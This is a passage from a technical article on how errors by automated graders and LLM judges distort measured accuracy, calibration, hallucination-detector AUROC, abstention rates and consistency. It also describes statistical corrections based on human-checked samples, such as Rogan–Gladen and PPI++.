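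A second judge helped only when one of the two was poor. Voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the voters' choice in 22 of them, and both were wrong about the same pair, so combining them gained nothing. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 pairs, but only seven of those conclusions matched the voters' choice. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes. Seven of the eight remaining conclusions were correct, but 15 of the 23 pairs were left undecided. Without human votes, an evaluator wouldn't know which of these two cases applied to a pair of judges that agreed.

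More verdicts from a poorly aligned judge didn't solve the problem either. With 25 verdicts per pair of systems, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs. With up to 100 verdicts, Sonnet still failed on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its results may reflect that setting more than the model.

These results concern preferences, not correctness. Opus and Sonnet may have agreed less with voters than the cheaper judges did because they gave more weight to accuracy and less to presentation, but Han and Kim couldn't test this. Each comparison also has only one user's vote, and individual votes are noisy. If the response that most users would prefer won 70% of individual votes, a judge that always picked it would agree with only 70% of the votes, for a κ of about 0.4. Some of the low agreement in the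 table is therefore due to noise in the votes.

The same noise makes it hard to tell whether the judges share a bias. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the vote on 15.8% of the comparisons where all three picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have picked a response that most people would consider worse. The noise in single votes averages out over whole pairs of systems, and there the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion among the 23. This suggests that noisy votes account for much of the overlap.

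## What grader error does to measures of confidence, hallucination and consistency

Accuracy needs only a correctness label for each response. Other metrics combine that label with a second input, such as the model's stated confidence, an uncertainty score, or the verdict on a later response to the same question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that standard calibration metrics need only a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each example, and that most benchmarks already provide both. But if the correctness judgments are wrong, the calibration metrics will be wrong too. Grader error can make a calibrated model look overconfident, a good hallucination detector look weak, and a consistent model look inconsistent.

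### A calibrated model that looks miscalibrated

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level. The formula for the raw score also applies within each level, so if a share *p* of the answers at one level is correct, the example grader accepts 0.15 + 0.80*p* of them. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the same relation for labels that flip at a fixed rate within each true class.

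| Stated confidence | Truly correct | Recorded as correct | The model appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% | overconfident by 5 points |
| 95% | 95% | 91% | overconfident by 4 points |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | calibrated |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | underconfident by 5 points |
| 20% | 20% | 31% | underconfident by 11 points |

A developer who adjusts this model's confidence to fit the recorded labels will make that confidence less accurate. It will be 91% for answers that are right 95% of the time, and 55% for answers that are right 50% of the time.

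The table assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same at every confidence level. These may differ, since unusual answers can be both harder to grade and given with less confidence. If sensitivity were 0.98 for answers given with 95% confidence and 0.85 for those given with 50%, the grader would accept 94% of the first group and 50% of the second, and the model would look almost perfectly calibrated.

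The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. As an example, the two-level model is a calibrated model that gives two-thirds of its answers with 95% confidence and the rest with 50%. Its accuracy is 80% and its true ECE is zero. The example grader marks 91% of the first group and 55% of the second correct, so the gaps are 4 and 5 points and the recorded ECE is 4.3 points. Average confidence (80%) is close to the raw score (79%), so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. A model that stated 91% and 55% for the same answers would have a recorded ECE of zero and a true one of 4.3 points.

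A very accurate grader's errors have little effect on measured calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared three ways of obtaining a model's confidence, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. Of 500 graded answers, 286 matched a reference or a listed alias exactly, and the researchers reviewed the other 214 by hand. They changed two verdicts, which left the ECEs of the three methods unchanged at 0.036, 0.191 and 0.260, so grading errors of this size couldn't explain the differences between them. The researchers note that they didn't establish whether the grader's errors were independent of the confidence scores.

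Larger errors are harder to rule out. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) used three judges to label models' answers. When 10–30% of the labels were randomly flipped, a calibration-based score fell gradually. But keeping only the answers on which all three judges agreed raised the average score from 0.073 to 0.320, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Cleaner labels may account for part of this increase, but dropping disputed answers also leaves easier ones, on which models may be better calibrated. Randomly flipping labels also doesn't test what happens when judges consistently reject one kind of answer.

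### When the wrong confidence rule wins

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lower score is better. If a grader wrongly rejects an answer given with 95% confidence, that answer's squared difference rises from 0.0025 to 0.9025. A wrong verdict on an answer given with 50% confidence doesn't change the score, because the difference is 0.5 either way.

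The two-level model has a true Brier score of 0.115, but its recorded score with the example grader is 0.139. If the model stated confidences of 91% and 55% instead, its true score would worsen slightly to 0.117, but its recorded score would improve slightly to 0.137. An evaluator who chose between the two versions by recorded Brier score would pick the miscalibrated one.

Feng and colleagues give an exact formula for this effect. Suppose two rules assign confidences p₁ and p₂ to the same answer, whose true label is *y* and whose label from the grader is *s*. The grader's error changes the difference between their squared gaps by

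−2(p₁ − p₂)(s − y).

An error therefore matters only if the rules assign different confidence to the answer, and it matters more when the difference is larger. In one example, the model's confidence in a correct answer was 1.00, and recalibration lowered it to 0.72. Exact match rejected the answer, which moved the comparison by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56 in favour of the recalibrated version. A grader that mostly rejects correct answers will favour whichever rule is less confident in those answers.

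To see whether this could change a practical decision, Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to fit and choose confidence rules for two models on three sets of questions. They then compared the chosen rules with the models' own stated confidence on 141 other answers that people had labelled. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Under exact-match labels, the chosen rules had a Brier score, where lower is better, 0.239 below that of the models' stated confidence, but under the human labels it was 0.103 above (interval 0.033 to 0.166).

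The effect was weaker in a repeat of the experiment on new questions. The chosen rule was worse by 0.017 under human labels, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first experiment, graders that used a language model and the reference answers did better than exact match, because the same rule scored best under these graders and under human labels. On the new questions, a recalibrated rule scored best under these graders, but the stated confidence scored best under human labels. These mistakes worsened the Brier score by at most 0.017, so there is little evidence that reference-based graders lead to seriously wrong choices.

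### Deciding when to answer

Some systems answer only when the model's confidence is above a threshold, which developers set by checking how often the answers above it are wrong. If the example grader supplies the labels, the recorded error rate of those answers is 5% plus 0.80 times their true error rate. A developer who allows a recorded error rate of 10% is therefore allowing a true rate of only 6.25%. A threshold meets a 5% limit only if every answer above it is correct, and no threshold can meet a lower limit.

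*IntroConformal* (2026) shows that label errors can make a system much less useful even when it meets its safety target. Its method filters claims a model makes about images, using labelled claims to set the threshold. The target was a risk of error of at most 10%. With the original labels, the system abstained 25% of the time and the measured risk was 5.4%. When the researchers randomly flipped 15% of the labels used to set the threshold, abstention rose to 77% and the risk fell below 0.1%, because the flips made the claims look riskier than they were. A grader that consistently accepts one kind of false claim could instead produce a threshold that is too low.

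Feng and colleagues found a similar loss in their first experiment. At a threshold of 0.8, the rules chosen with exact-match labels accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than rules based on the models' stated confidence, but only 7.8 fewer wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a correct one gains, as a threshold of 0.8 implies, the net loss is 26 points per 100 answers. At a threshold of 0.9, where a wrong answer loses nine times as many, the chosen rules scored 13.5 points higher. That reversal depends on 19 answers to which the models had assigned a confidence of exactly 0.9.

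### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Many hallucination detectors give each answer an uncertainty score that isn't a probability, so evaluators can't check its calibration. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly.

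With an imperfect grader, the evaluator compares accepted answers with rejected ones. Let *a* be the share of accepted answers that are really wrong, and *b* the share of rejected answers that are really correct. If the evaluator draws one answer from each group, there are three possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The accepted answer has the lower score with a probability equal to the true AUROC.
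- Both labels are wrong, with probability ab. The pair is the wrong way round, so the probability is 1 minus the true AUROC.
- One label is wrong. Both answers are then correct or both are incorrect, and the probability is one half.

Adding these up gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5).

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) set out this calculation in an appendix to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. It requires the grader's mistakes to be unrelated to the uncertainty score, both among correct answers and among incorrect ones. The shares *a* and *b* differ from the grader's error rates, which are calculated over the truly correct and truly incorrect answers. The shares are calculated over the accepted and rejected answers, so they depend on how accurate the model is. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) warns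 against confusing the two in a similar formula.

| Model's true accuracy | a | b | 1 − a − b | A true AUROC of 0.80 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 3.8% | 19.0% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 95% | 0.8% | 52.8% | 0.46 | 0.64 |

All three rows use the example grader. In the last row, more than half of the rejected answers are correct, so even a perfect detector would have an observed AUROC of only 0.73. As models improve, their hallucination detectors will therefore appear to get worse, even if they work as well as before.

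Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simpler formula. If each label is wrong with probability *p*, then

observed AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

This is the same as the formula above when *a* and *b* both equal *p*. Their appendix states the two assumptions that make *a* and *b* equal, which are that labels flip at random regardless of the answer and that correct and incorrect answers are equally common. The second assumption fails for an accurate model. If a model is right 95% of the time and the grader errs on 5% of correct and 5% of incorrect answers, the simpler formula predicts that a true value of 0.80 will be measured as 0.77. It will actually be measured as 0.65, because half of the answers the grader rejects are correct.

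Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, reach the same result as the simpler formula for balanced data and point out that label errors lower the scores of good detectors most. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect detector's AUROC drops from 1.00 to 0.90, while one at 0.60 drops only to 0.58. They also calculate that in the worst case, where the wrong labels fall on the answers that matter most to the ranking, the same 10% could shift AUROC by up to 0.20, even for a mediocre detector.

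The SALT benchmark avoids the need for a grader model. A program generates tasks such as multiplying matrices, each with one long correct answer known in advance, and marks each small part of the response by exact comparison. In tests of more than 50 models, reasoning improved accuracy but made confidence worse at separating right parts from wrong ones, with a median fall in AUROC of about 5% for reasoning models. Because the labels are exact, this fall cannot be explained by the compression that grader error causes as accuracy rises.

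Exact comparison still depends on a criterion. SALT compares parts by position, so if a model leaves out one element, every later element can be marked wrong. Amit and colleagues tried aligning the two sequences before comparing them, which raised the measured accuracy, but they kept the strict rule because a correct value in the wrong row of a matrix is usually useless.

If the grader's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, an evaluator can still use AUROC to compare detectors on the same responses. The errors shrink every detector's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, apart from chance. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with showing in 2015 that, in a similar setting, the classifier with the best AUROC on corrupted labels also has the best AUROC on clean ones. The ranking may change when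 detectors are compared across different models, because the factor depends on each model's accuracy.

### When length affects both the label and the uncertainty score

Grader errors can change how detectors rank if whatever causes the errors also affects the uncertainty scores. Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias, and their main example is response length. One common uncertainty score is based on the probability the model assigned to its whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). Each token's probability is below 1, so longer responses tend to look more uncertain. Graders that measure word overlap also tend to reject longer responses. When such a grader rejects a long correct answer, the uncertainty score appears to have detected a mistake.

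In a worked example, a model is right 80% of the time, half of its responses are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. The grader rejects every wrong answer but accepts 95% of the short correct answers and only 50% of the long correct ones.

| Uncertainty score | True AUROC | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response (long = uncertain) | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| A useful signal unrelated to length | 0.80 | 0.64 |

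By these labels, a worthless detector beats a good one. More data wouldn't help, because the errors aren't random.

Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect by changing only the grader. They scored eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, on four models and four question sets, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Response length alone was competitive as an uncertainty measure when the grader used word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when a language model did the grading.

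To find out which graders to trust, the study had four people label each of 450 answers. The language-model graders agreed with people best. Most of the others depended heavily on the threshold for accepting an answer, and the best threshold differed between question sets. The annotators saw the reference answer and were told not to use their own knowledge, so their labels show which graders compare answers well but can't reveal errors in the answer key. All 450 answers came from one Qwen model, and the prompted judge was a larger Qwen model. If the judge favours answers from related models, this sample can't show how it would grade answers from others.

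*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) similarly tested hallucination detectors on answers from a Llama model and a Mistral model, first with labels from ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, and then with labels from GPT-4o mini. The table gives AUROC on the NQ-Open questions.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
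| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Eigenscore | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| eRank | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between several answers to the same question, and the last two detectors use the model's internal activations. The paper reports the fall in the first row as 45.9%, which is the drop divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the fall is 31%. It is more informative to compare the scores with 0.5, which is what a useless detector would get. The detector lost about three-quarters of its advantage over that score.

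The scores didn't always fall under the judge's labels. On another set of questions, perplexity rose from 0.73 to 0.79 and semantic entropy from 0.77 to 0.83 for the Llama model. This would be expected if ROUGE-L's errors were unrelated to those scores there but matched the detectors' biases on the Mistral answers. Eigenscore and eRank correlated strongly with response length for both models, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.89, and ROUGE-L put responses of more than 100 tokens below its acceptance threshold whether or not they were right. When the researchers repeated sentences in the Mistral answers without changing their content, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after four repetitions.

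The judge in this study also makes mistakes. People labelled 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. They found that about 74% of the answers the judge labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 40% of those ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations. The share for all answers could be quite different, since this sample consists largely of disputed cases. But if a noticeable share of the judge's rejections were mistakes, the AUROCs calculated from its labels would be too low.

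Length may also be a genuine sign of error. Under the judge's labels, the average length of several answers reached an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73. These figures come from prompts with worked examples, while Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. To find out whether long answers are really worse, an evaluator needs a grader whose errors don't depend on length.

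Language-model graders can share other biases with an uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues mention vocabulary and writing style, which could influence both a judge and a model asked to state its own confidence. The risk is greatest when one model does both jobs. If it confidently gives a wrong answer and then, as the judge, marks that answer correct, its confidence will look more reliable than it is.

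### Choosing a favourable grader

Since rankings depend on the grader, a researcher can make a new method look better by choosing a favorable one. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each uncertainty method ranked in the top three on question-answering tests, first with AUROC averaged over several judges and then with whichever grader suited the method best. The top-three rate rose from 12.5% to 44.4% for perplexity, from 12.5% to 50% for a method based on the least probable token, and from 31.2% to 56.2% for answer length, but did not rise for TokenSAR.

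Researchers can also choose a poor grader by accident. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used implementations of two word-overlap measures return zero if either text is too short, meaning fewer than two words for one measure and fewer than four for the other. Most of the reference answers in their datasets had only one or two words, which meant many correct answers could never pass.

They recommend running several judges with different models and prompts, calculating AUROC separately for each, and reporting the average. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the result reached 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten added little. Judging all their experiments cost about $40.

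Averaging AUROC across judges makes it harder to pick a judge that gives a favourable result, but it doesn't stop grader errors from pulling AUROC towards 0.5. With balanced data and three judges that each err at random on 10% of answers, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 for every judge, so the average is also 0.74. A majority vote on each answer would give 0.78, because it lowers the error rate to 2.8% if the judges err independently. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using a program instead of judges for tasks where a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on generated code.

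### Abstentions and hallucination rates

A hallucination rate counts wrong answers, but evaluators differ on what to divide by and on whether a refusal counts. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 100 incorrectly and declines 200, its hallucination rate is 10% of all questions or 12.5% of those it attempted. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, which would make the rate 30%. Counting refusals this way also affects the scores of hallucination detectors. If a model says "I don't know" in the same words every time, its uncertainty score may be low, and a detector that relies on this score will be marked wrong for not flagging the refusal, even though the model made no false claim.

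With three verdicts, sensitivity and specificity no longer fully describe the grader. The evaluator also needs to know how often the grader mistakes abstentions for answers and answers for abstentions. In the next table, the example grader judges attempted answers as before but marks 10% of abstentions as incorrect. The eager model is the one just described. The cautious model answers 500 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines 480.

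| Responses recorded as incorrect, per 1,000 questions | Eager model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 85 | 17 |
| Correct answers | 35 | 25 |
| Abstentions | 20 | 48 |
| Recorded hallucination rate | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| True hallucination rate | 10.0% | 2.0% |

The eager model's actual hallucination rate is five times the cautious model's, but its recorded rate is only about 1.6 times as high. More than half of the cautious model's recorded hallucinations are cases where it declined to answer. A developer who relied on the recorded rates would see little benefit in training a model to abstain.

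Graders do mark abstentions as incorrect answers, though perhaps rarely. In the manual review for *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, one of the 214 answers was "I don't know", which the grading procedure had recorded as incorrect. The 10% rate is therefore an illustration, and an evaluator should measure the actual rate on a sample of abstentions.

How a study treats abstentions can also change its conclusion. In the second experiment by Feng and colleagues, the chosen confidence rule was worse than the stated confidence by 0.017 with 32 abstentions left out, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting the abstentions as failures raises the difference to 0.051, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.089, which excludes zero.

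Graders sometimes decline to give a verdict. Feng and colleagues ran four early graders twice and found that 79–89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct. Each grader marked only 9 to 28 answers this way, so dropping them slightly understates the accuracy of any model that is correct less often than these answers were. Counting them as incorrect would cause a larger error.

### Apparent changes of mind

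Some tests measure whether a model changes its answers when challenged. The evaluator asks a question, objects to the answer whether or not it is right, and grades the model's second response. The usual measure is the share of initially correct answers that become incorrect.

A model that never changes its answer should have a reversal rate of zero. But if the example grader errs independently on the two responses, it accepts a correct answer and then rejects it with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%. For a wrong answer, the probability is 0.15 × 0.85 = 12.75%. If the model is 80% accurate, the grader accepts the first response and rejects the second on 0.8 × 4.75% + 0.2 × 12.75% = 6.35% of all questions. It accepts 79% of the first responses, so the apparent reversal rate is 6.35/79, or about 8%.

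| Model's true accuracy | Accepted first, then rejected | Rejected first, then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 19% |
| 80% | 8% | 30% |
| 95% | 6% | 57% |

The last column would look like a model correcting its own mistakes. A 95% accurate model seems to fix more than half of them when the evaluator objects, although it hasn't changed any answers. Its raw score stays the same because equal numbers of verdicts change in each direction. A change in the overall score is therefore safer to report than either reversal rate, provided the grading works the same way in both rounds.

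Real reversals add to the apparent ones caused by grader error. If the 80% accurate model changes 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones, the recorded reversal rate is about 16%.

These figures assume that the grader's errors in the two rounds are independent, which is unlikely when the two responses are nearly identical. Feng and colleagues ran a yes-or-no judge twice on the same answers, and about 1.8% of its verdicts changed. Independent errors at its sensitivity of about 0.80 and specificity of about 0.97 would have changed at least 5% of the verdicts, and up to 32% if most of the answers were correct. Most of the judge's errors were therefore consistent, and would cancel out if the model repeated its answer word for word.

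But models rarely repeat themselves word for word after an objection. They may apologise, explain their reasoning or mention the user's suggested answer, and any of these can cause grading errors. Suppose the example grader's sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.88 on such responses. For the 80% accurate model that never changes its answer, the apparent reversal rate rises to about 15%. The raw score also falls by 5.6 points, so the model now appears to give way even when judged by its overall score.

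Grader error also distorts measures of consistency over repeated attempts. Some evaluators ask each question five times and count it as solved only if every response is correct. If the model is always right but the grader independently rejects 5% of correct responses, only about 77% of questions pass. Other evaluators count a question as solved if at least one of five responses is correct. If the grader independently accepts 15% of wrong responses, a model that is always wrong gets credit for about 56% of questions.

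An evaluator can avoid most of these errors by checking whether the responses give the same answer, then grading each distinct answer once. A model that keeps its answer after an objection then appears to reverse itself only where the check fails. In the repeated test, the question the model always gets right passes 95% of the time instead of 77%, and the one it always gets wrong gets credit 15% of the time instead of 56%, provided the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

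## Correcting a score with a human-checked sample

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the model's true accuracy from the raw score. To estimate the two rates, people label a sample of responses that the grader has also marked. The correction depends on how many responses people label, which ones they label, and whether the grader errs on them as often as it does on the rest. The calculations below treat the human labels as correct, though people also make mistakes.

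### Reversing the formula

The raw score equals (1 − specificity) + J × true accuracy. Solving for the accuracy gives

estimated accuracy = (raw score + specificity − 1) / J.

W. J. Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the example grader and a raw score of 91%, it gives (0.91 + 0.85 − 1)/0.80 = 95%, which is the true accuracy.

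In practice the evaluator has only estimates of the two rates. Suppose the example grader has accepted 1,820 of 2,000 responses from a model that is right 95% of the time. The evaluator draws another 200 of the model's responses at random, and both people and the grader mark them.

| | People mark correct | People mark incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 184 | 1 | 185 |
| Grader rejects | 8 | 7 | 15 |
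| Total | 192 | 8 | 200 |

In this sample the sensitivity is 184/192 = 95.8%, the specificity is 7/8 = 87.5% and J is 0.83. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is therefore (0.91 + 0.875 − 1)/0.833 = 94.2%. Estimated rates can also give impossible results. If the grader had accepted 97% of the 2,000 responses, the same rates would give an estimate of 101.4%.

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate. Let *p* be the raw score on *n* graded responses, *a* the estimated accuracy, and *s* and *t* the sensitivity and specificity, measured on *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect responses. Then

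variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² t(1 − t)/m₀ + a² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J².

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this. With the example grader's true rates, 2,000 graded responses and 100 checked responses of each kind, the margin is 5.3 points. Nearly all of it comes from the last term, the uncertainty about sensitivity, which alone would give a margin of 5.1 points. Grading more responses would therefore barely reduce the margin. If the evaluator knew both rates exactly, the margin would be 1.6 points.

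This formula is unreliable when a rate is estimated from only a few responses, such as the eight incorrect ones in the sample. Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each rate, adjusting the raw score in a similar way, and shifting the interval's centre slightly. For the sample above, the adjusted interval runs from 89.1% to 98.0%. In simulations with a grader whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the adjusted interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. An interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except when the true accuracy was near the value at which the grader's two kinds of error cancel.

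### How many correct and incorrect responses to check

The two rates don't matter equally. The variance formula weights uncertainty about specificity by (1 − a)², which is only 0.0025 for a model that is right 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues show that when both rates are close to 1, the interval is shortest if

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − t)/(1 − s)].

For the example grader and a raw score of 91%, this means checking 171 correct and 29 incorrect responses. For a model that is right 60% of the time and has a raw score of 63%, the split is nearly even.

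| Checked responses (correct / incorrect) | Margin if the model is right 95% of the time | Margin if the model is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 5.3 points | 5.4 points |
| 171 / 29 | 4.3 points | 7.4 points |
| 190 / 10 | 4.2 points | 11.6 points |

The last row shows the split that 200 random responses from the more accurate model would have on average. In the middle column, it does slightly better than the rule's split because the rule is an approximation. But the same 200 responses would work poorly for correcting the weaker model's score, which depends much more on specificity.

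An evaluator also can't choose incorrect responses before someone has labelled them. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of, say, ten responses of each kind, then using the measured rates to decide how to split the rest. But if the model is right 95% of the time, finding 100 incorrect responses would take about 2,000 labels, enough to measure the accuracy directly to within a percentage point. The evaluator could take incorrect responses from weaker models instead, but then has to assume that the grader catches their mistakes as often as it catches those of the model being evaluated.

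The correction may not be worth making, since the evaluator could just report the share of human-checked responses that people marked correct. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score has lower variance than that share, assuming that people label a random sample and the grader scores an unlimited number of responses. By their condition, the example grader is worth using when the model is right between about 22% and 90% of the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a grader would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 96% each to be worth using.

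None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough at any level of accuracy when users' votes were treated as the truth, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. Single votes are noisy, which makes every judge look less accurate than it is. On AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the human labels and uses the grader's verdicts to adjust them:

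estimate = share people marked correct + λ × (grader's score on the main set − grader's score on the checked sample).

In the original method λ is 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the lowest variance.

In the sample above, people marked 96% of the responses correct. The grader accepted 92.5% of the sample but only 91% of the main set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many correct responses by chance. PPI subtracts the full difference of 1.5 points, giving 94.5%. PPI++ first multiplies the difference by a weight, which is below 1 here. In the sample, 99.5% of the accepted responses were correct, but so were 53% of the rejected ones, so replacing a rejected response with an accepted one adds only 0.46 correct responses on average. The best weight is slightly lower than this, at 0.42, because the grader's acceptance rate on the main set is also uncertain.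 The PPI++ estimate is therefore 96 − 0.42 × 1.5 = 95.4%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. The margins in the next table use the example grader's true rates.

| Method | Estimate from the sample above | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 checked responses of each kind | – | 5.3 points |
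| Rogan–Gladen, 200 random responses | 94.2% | 4.2 points |
| PPI | 94.5% | 3.4 points |
| Human labels alone | 96.0% | 3.0 points |
| PPI++ | 95.4% | 2.5 points |

Rogan–Gladen comes last because it uses the human labels only to measure the grader. It ignores the most direct evidence about the model, that people marked 96% of its responses correct. It also divides by J, which magnifies every error in the raw score and in the two rates. PPI uses the direct evidence but gives the grader's verdicts too much weight for a model this accurate, so it adds more noise than it removes. PPI++ sets the weight, λ, according to how informative the verdicts are. If they carried no information, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be almost the same as one from the human labels alone. With a reasonably large sample, PPI++ is therefore unlikely to be much less accurate than the human labels alone.

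Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ is as good as any method can be in large samples when grades are yes or no, labels are drawn at random and nothing else is known about the responses. Two other methods match it. In the first, the evaluator replaces each verdict with the share of checked responses with that verdict that were correct, then averages over all responses. In the sample above, each accepted response counts as 0.995 and each rejected one as 0.533, which again gives 95.4%. The second is maximum likelihood, which estimates the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. When grades run from 1 to 5, the replacement method can do better than PPI++ because it estimates a separate value for each grade, while PPI++ assumes a linear relationship between the grader's grades and the human ones.

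Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as the checked sample. They aimed for intervals that contain the true win rate 90% of the time. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the interval around the raw score never contained the true win rate. PPI++ and the two methods that match it came close to 90%, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide on average. PPI's were 35 to 44 points wide and Rogan–Gladen's 76 to 96. But each checked sample had only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points. The corrections removed the judges' bias, but there is no sign that verdicts this poor made the estimates more precise than the votes alone would.

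Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, modify maximum likelihood because the fitted sensitivity and specificity can drift to implausible values when labels are few. Their method keeps each rate within a range that the human-checked sample makes plausible, by default one that contains the rate with 75% probability. This adds a small bias but reduces variance. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the methods that treat all responses alike. When they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately, it was up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were few.

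### How many labels a grader can save

With the example grader and PPI++, 200 human labels are as informative as about 300 human labels without a grader. Even with unlimited graded responses, the 200 labels would be only as informative as about 320.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to the example grader, because its verdicts are right 94.5% of the time and the model's answers are right 95% of the time.

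To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model's answers and a judge's verdicts are each wrong 5% of the time. The most useful such judge would reject every wrong answer, and its only errors would be rejections of correct ones. It would then reject 10% of answers, half of them wrongly. A rejected answer would have an even chance of being correct, so someone would still have to find out how many of the rejected answers are wrong. If this judge could grade an unlimited number of answers, each human label would be worth 1.9 human labels without a judge.

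Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments. The limit matters most for new models that may be better than every available judge. It need not apply to a grader with a good reference answer. If the grader accepted 99.5% of correct responses and rejected 95% of incorrect ones, using it could reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to about seven. But the correction would also be less necessary, because a model that is right 95% of the time would get a raw score of 94.8%.

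### When the checked sample comes from somewhere else

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators like to reuse them. The checked sample may come from an older model or an earlier version of the test, and so have a different share of correct responses. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. In their simulation, the model under test was right 50% of the time, and accuracy in the checked sample ranged from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across that range.

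The same thing happens with the example grader if the checked responses come from an older model that is right 80% of the time. The new model is right 95% of the time, and its raw score is 91%. With a sample large enough to ignore chance, but still a tenth of the size of the main set, the methods give:

| Method | Estimate for the new model |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 80% |
| PPI++ | 88% |
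| Replacing each verdict with the share correct in the sample | 89% |
| PPI | 92% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 95% |

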